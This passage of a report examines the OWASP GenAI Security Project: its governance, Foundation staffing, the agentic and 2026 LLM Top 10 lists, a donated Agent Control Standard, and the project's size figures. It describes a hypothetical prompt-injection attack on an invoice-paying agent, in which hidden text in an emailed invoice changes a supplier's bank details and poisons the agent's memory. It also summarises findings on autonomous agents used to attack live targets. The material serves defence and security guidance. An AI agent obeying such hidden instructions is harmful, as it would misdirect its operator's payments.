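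The project's directors and initiative leads probably fall outside this group, unless the Global Board has formally delegated powers to them. Someone who edits a guide to the kind of products their employer sells would still have a duty to disclose the conflict, but no regular check would catch them if they didn't. OWASP's newer *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* (2025) leaves the same gap because it covers only the Global Board.

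### What the Foundation provides

The project's sponsors pay an invoice from OWASP, so the Foundation administers even the money the project raises itself. On March 24, 2026, the Global Board approved a budget with about $4.8 million in income and a deficit of about $217,000. According to OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026) minutes, the directors discussed the GenAI project as one of those "raising and spending larger amounts". They intended to keep separate accounts for such projects and let them spend in line with what they raised. This gives a project with many sponsors considerable freedom, but it isn't a grant, and the minutes don't mention extra money for flagships.

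The Foundation was also short of staff. Two employees had recently left, and late payments had delayed work on the website. Four days after the meeting, these problems were affecting the AI Exchange, the other AI security flagship. Van der Veer (2026) told the Global Board in *Need signing contact* that his team might lose the venue for a policy forum in Washington, apparently the event at which MOSAIC was founded in April. The AI Exchange's own sponsors were paying for the forum. The venue contract had been waiting ten days for a signature, and another request, about a sponsor, had been open for 45 days.

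Springett, by then chair of the Global Board, replied that the directors could not sign contracts themselves. At the March meeting they had voted 3 to 2 to raise the amount the executive director, van der Stock, could approve alone from $10,000 to $25,000, but this did not help while van der Stock was hard to reach. Van der Stock apologized, could not find a signing request in the inbox, and asked the team to use the Foundation's ticket system in future.

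This was one complaint during a staff shortage, and it came from the AI Exchange rather than the GenAI Security Project. Still, the contract for the AI Exchange's event wasn't signed on time, even though the project had been a flagship for a year and had the money. The GenAI Security Project depends on the same staff, and it promises its sponsors an invoice within 72 hours. The Foundation planned to bring in a director of corporate relations on April 1, partly to raise money for projects. OWASP has since appointed Lori Meagher as associate executive director.

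## What has the project produced since, and how large is it?

Much of the project's new work has been about AI agents. Its agent initiative began in December 2024 and published its first guide, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in early 2025, shortly before the project became a flagship. The guide uses threat modeling, which means examining a system part by part to work out where an attacker could interfere and what would stop them. The LLM Top 10 instead ranks the most serious risks.

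Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, keeps notes on each supplier and instructs the bank to pay them. An attacker emails an invoice with hidden text saying that a supplier has changed banks. A developer who knows the LLM Top 10 would recognize this as prompt injection, and might ask whether the agent should be able to pay anyone without approval. A threat model would also cover what happens after the false bank details enter the agent's notes. The agent may use them again next month, when there is no malicious invoice to find, or pass them to another agent that trusts it.

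### A second Top 10

OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10, 2025. The LLM list already had an entry on excessive agency, but two of the initiative's leaders, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they felt the project had to cover the subject in more depth. A single entry has little room for what can go wrong when a model can plan, remember and delegate.

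The risks on the new list include hijacking an agent's behavior, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges. Contributors who commented on the release also mentioned poisoned memory, manipulation of people who trust an agent, and cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others. The false bank details in the invoice agent's notes would be poisoned memory, and if a second agent acted on them, that would be a cascading failure.

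The leaders of the LLM list later distinguished it from the agentic list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's blog post that quotes the 2026 edition, explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor. A team building a chatbot that only answers questions from a manual probably needs only the LLM list, while the invoice agent's developers need both. The lists still overlap, since excessive agency remains on the LLM list with a reference to the agentic one.

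According to OWASP, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the agentic list over "more than a year" of work. OWASP had announced the initiative on December 15, 2024, just under a year before the list came out, so either work began before the announcement or the duration was rounded up. A review board with members from bodies such as NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the list. OWASP called the resulting guidance "data-driven", but it described a process of expert input and review, with no formula for weighing opinions against incident records. OWASP introduced such a formula for the LLM list eight months later.

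The initiative has also published material to help people address risks they already know about. It includes a guide to building secure agents, a report on governance and regulation, and FinBot, an application for practicing attacks. By March 2026 the project also had a guide to securing servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. In June it added a maturity framework, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes as a way for organizations to match their governance to the agents they deploy.

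### A standard from outside

On September 2, 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced a new Agent Control Standard. The announcement's headline used the word "debuts", but according to the text, an unnamed donor gave the standard to the project.

The standard covers "runtime enforcement", or controlling what an agent does while it is running. The two Top 10 lists help a team decide what to guard against, and the standard is meant to help the team implement those protections. For the invoice agent, a runtime control could stop any payment to a bank account that an employee hasn't confirmed, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

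It is too early to tell whether the Agent Control Standard will become a standard in practice. The announcement describes it in two sentences and names no company that uses it. Rick Caccia, the chief executive of WitnessAI, called it an important step, but WitnessAI had just become a Gold sponsor. Much will depend on whether agent makers build it into their products.

### How the 2026 list used incident data

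OWASP (2026) published the new edition of the LLM Top 10 on August 3. The volunteers had relied on experts' judgment for earlier editions. This time they also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. They built programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that it was the first time the project had enough data "for it to really weigh into the decision making."

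The experts' vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders worried that one unusual year of incidents could override what hundreds of practitioners had learned. They wanted the data to change an entry's rank only where the experts' perception and the evidence differed widely.

Both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise from sixth place to third. Unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up an application's costs or overload it, climbed further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list. The rise of excessive agency matters more for the project's direction because it brings the original list closer to the work on agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces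 or single-step tools when the list began, but that agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm by 2026.

The vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, where a model gives a wrong answer that seems credible, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. It moved up from ninth to seventh.

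The final ranking can't be a simple weighted average of the two rankings. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best 11th in the incidents, which gives an average of 3.5 or worse:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti says it was the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agreed. If it ranked second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it ahead of prompt injection. The team presumably combined scores rather than ranks, so a big enough lead in the vote could make up for a small number of incidents.

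The project's leaders attribute the lack of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible but also convenient, because it lets the leaders treat a lack of incidents as a reason to keep the entry at the top. To apply the explanation fairly, the team would have to consider whether good defenses had also reduced incidents for other risks. Another, simpler reason may be that vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, so a hidden instruction that fools an assistant once may never get an entry.

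The misinformation result seems more useful because it shows practitioners something they had underestimated. A wrong answer used to stay in a chat window, where a person might notice it, but now an agent can act on it. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent security flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for.

### Containing a model that someone has fooled

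The main advice in the 2026 edition is to design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can't do much harm, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. The 2023 list already gave similar advice on prompt injection, but the advice now applies to all ten entries. *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a column in which Wilson recommended that an agent have read-only tools where possible and act with the permissions of the user it is helping. He also recommended that a separate checkpoint apply the company's rules to the agent's requests and that a person approve anything that is hard to reverse.

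Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system could make it less secure, because it needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. He accepts the principle of limiting damage but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps. He argued that an agent behaves slightly differently every time it runs, so nobody can approve its behavior in advance. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly and adapt.

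Maccherone is right that reviewing an agent once before release is not enough. But detecting a failure quickly doesn't help much if the agent has already sent the money or deleted the only copy of a file. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth made the stronger point in the same article that a company can set firm limits on what a model may reach even though it can't predict what the model will do. A company can give the invoice agent a strict payment limit and still let it learn from its mistakes.

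### Two reports from October 2026

The project has published at least two more guides since the September announcement. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases for testing a generative AI system, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and repair. It covers agents as well as models, and calls for findings that others can reproduce.

The research group on exploit generation, which began in June 2024, also produced a second report, OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026). The report compares attacks on live targets by autonomous agents and by people with an AI's help. Both methods reduced, but did not eliminate, the need for expertise. The agents were often noisy and repetitive, which should make them easier for defenders to notice, while attacks led by a person could be quieter.

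### Members, followers and contributors

The project has published several figures for its size, and they count different things:

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Over 10,000 | Slack, LinkedIn and newsletter audiences combined | Project leaders |
| March 2025 | Over 600 | Contributing experts, from 18 countries and 130 companies | OWASP press release |
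| March 2025 | Nearly 8,000 | Active members | OWASP press release |
| December 2025 | Over 100 | Contributors to the agentic Top 10 | OWASP |
| March 2026 | Over 25,000 | "Members", with no definition | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| September 2026 | Over 30,000 | Members on LinkedIn | OWASP GenAI Security Project |

The February 2025 figure of 10,000 people adds together Slack users, LinkedIn followers and newsletter readers, so the same person could be counted three times. The lower figure of 8,000 in March therefore almost certainly doesn't mean the project shrank.

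For the same reason, the figures of 8,000 and 30,000 don't show that the community nearly quadrupled. The "30,000 Members" in the September headline are members on LinkedIn, which the release mentions only further down. People can follow a project there with one click, without contributing any work. The 25,000 in March 2026 was probably a LinkedIn figure too, since it fits well with the 30,000 six months later.

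The project's own figures don't support the phrase "thousands of contributors", meaning people who have written, reviewed or otherwise worked on something. The highest specific figure it has given is 600 experts, in March 2025, and in September 2026 it credited "hundreds" with the new LLM list. According to the official release, the agentic list had over 100 contributors, but Katz and Del Rosario wrote that "hundreds" had joined them. Either number could be right, depending on whether someone who left a single comment on a draft counts.

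The project prominently names far fewer people. In slides for a NIST event, Sotiropoulos also mentioned hundreds of contributors to the agent initiative but named a core team of nine. One of the nine, Rock Lambros, also leads the LLM list with Wilson, so adding up each publication's names would count some people more than once. The LLM initiative's page on OWASP's website names seven workstream leads without saying which workstream each one leads. At least two of them, Hyrum Anderson and Vasilios Mavroudis, sit on the agent initiative's review board, so someone may have copied the list from there.

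The project has hundreds of contributors and tens of thousands of followers. That is a lot of people for a volunteer project, though a few dozen of them probably do most of the work.

### Who uses the guidance?

People downloaded the 2026 LLM list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project. This shows strong interest, but it doesn't measure how many people read the list or changed anything because of it.

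Governments and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, have cited the project's work. These citations are better evidence than downloads because someone had to judge the material worth citing, but they don't show how many companies follow it.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO and the EU's AI Act. A company that already follows one of these can look up which of its existing controls help against, say, prompt injection. The links aren't evidence that these bodies have adopted OWASP's work, because OWASP's volunteers drew them, and anyone can map their own list to a NIST framework without NIST's involvement. The 2026 LLM list has a smaller mapping to nine frameworks. Three of these are OWASP's own, although Invicti describes all nine as "external".

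Some companies have described how they use the material. Satoshi Imai of Fujitsu, which is a sponsor, said in the March 2026 release that the company draws on the project's mappings and practices in developing its scanners for agents and LLMs. Many of the endorsements of the agentic list also came from people with a connection to it. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who was on the board that reviewed the list, called it "technically sound". His opinion is valuable because he knows the subject, but it isn't independent evidence that NIST uses the list.

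Little of this can be credited to flagship status. Official references to the list came before the promotion, and membership had already risen by about 45 percent in the five months before the March 2025 announcement. Springett had cited the project's community engagement as a reason to promote it, so the growth helped bring about the promotion. No later figure counts the same kind of member, so it is impossible to tell whether growth sped up afterwards. Even if it did, the cause could have been that companies were starting to use agents and needed advice about them.

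The Agent Control Standard is a possible exception. Flagship status could have helped attract it, since its donor may have wanted a project with official standing. But OWASP's name and the project's existing work on agents would have been good reasons to donate it anyway.
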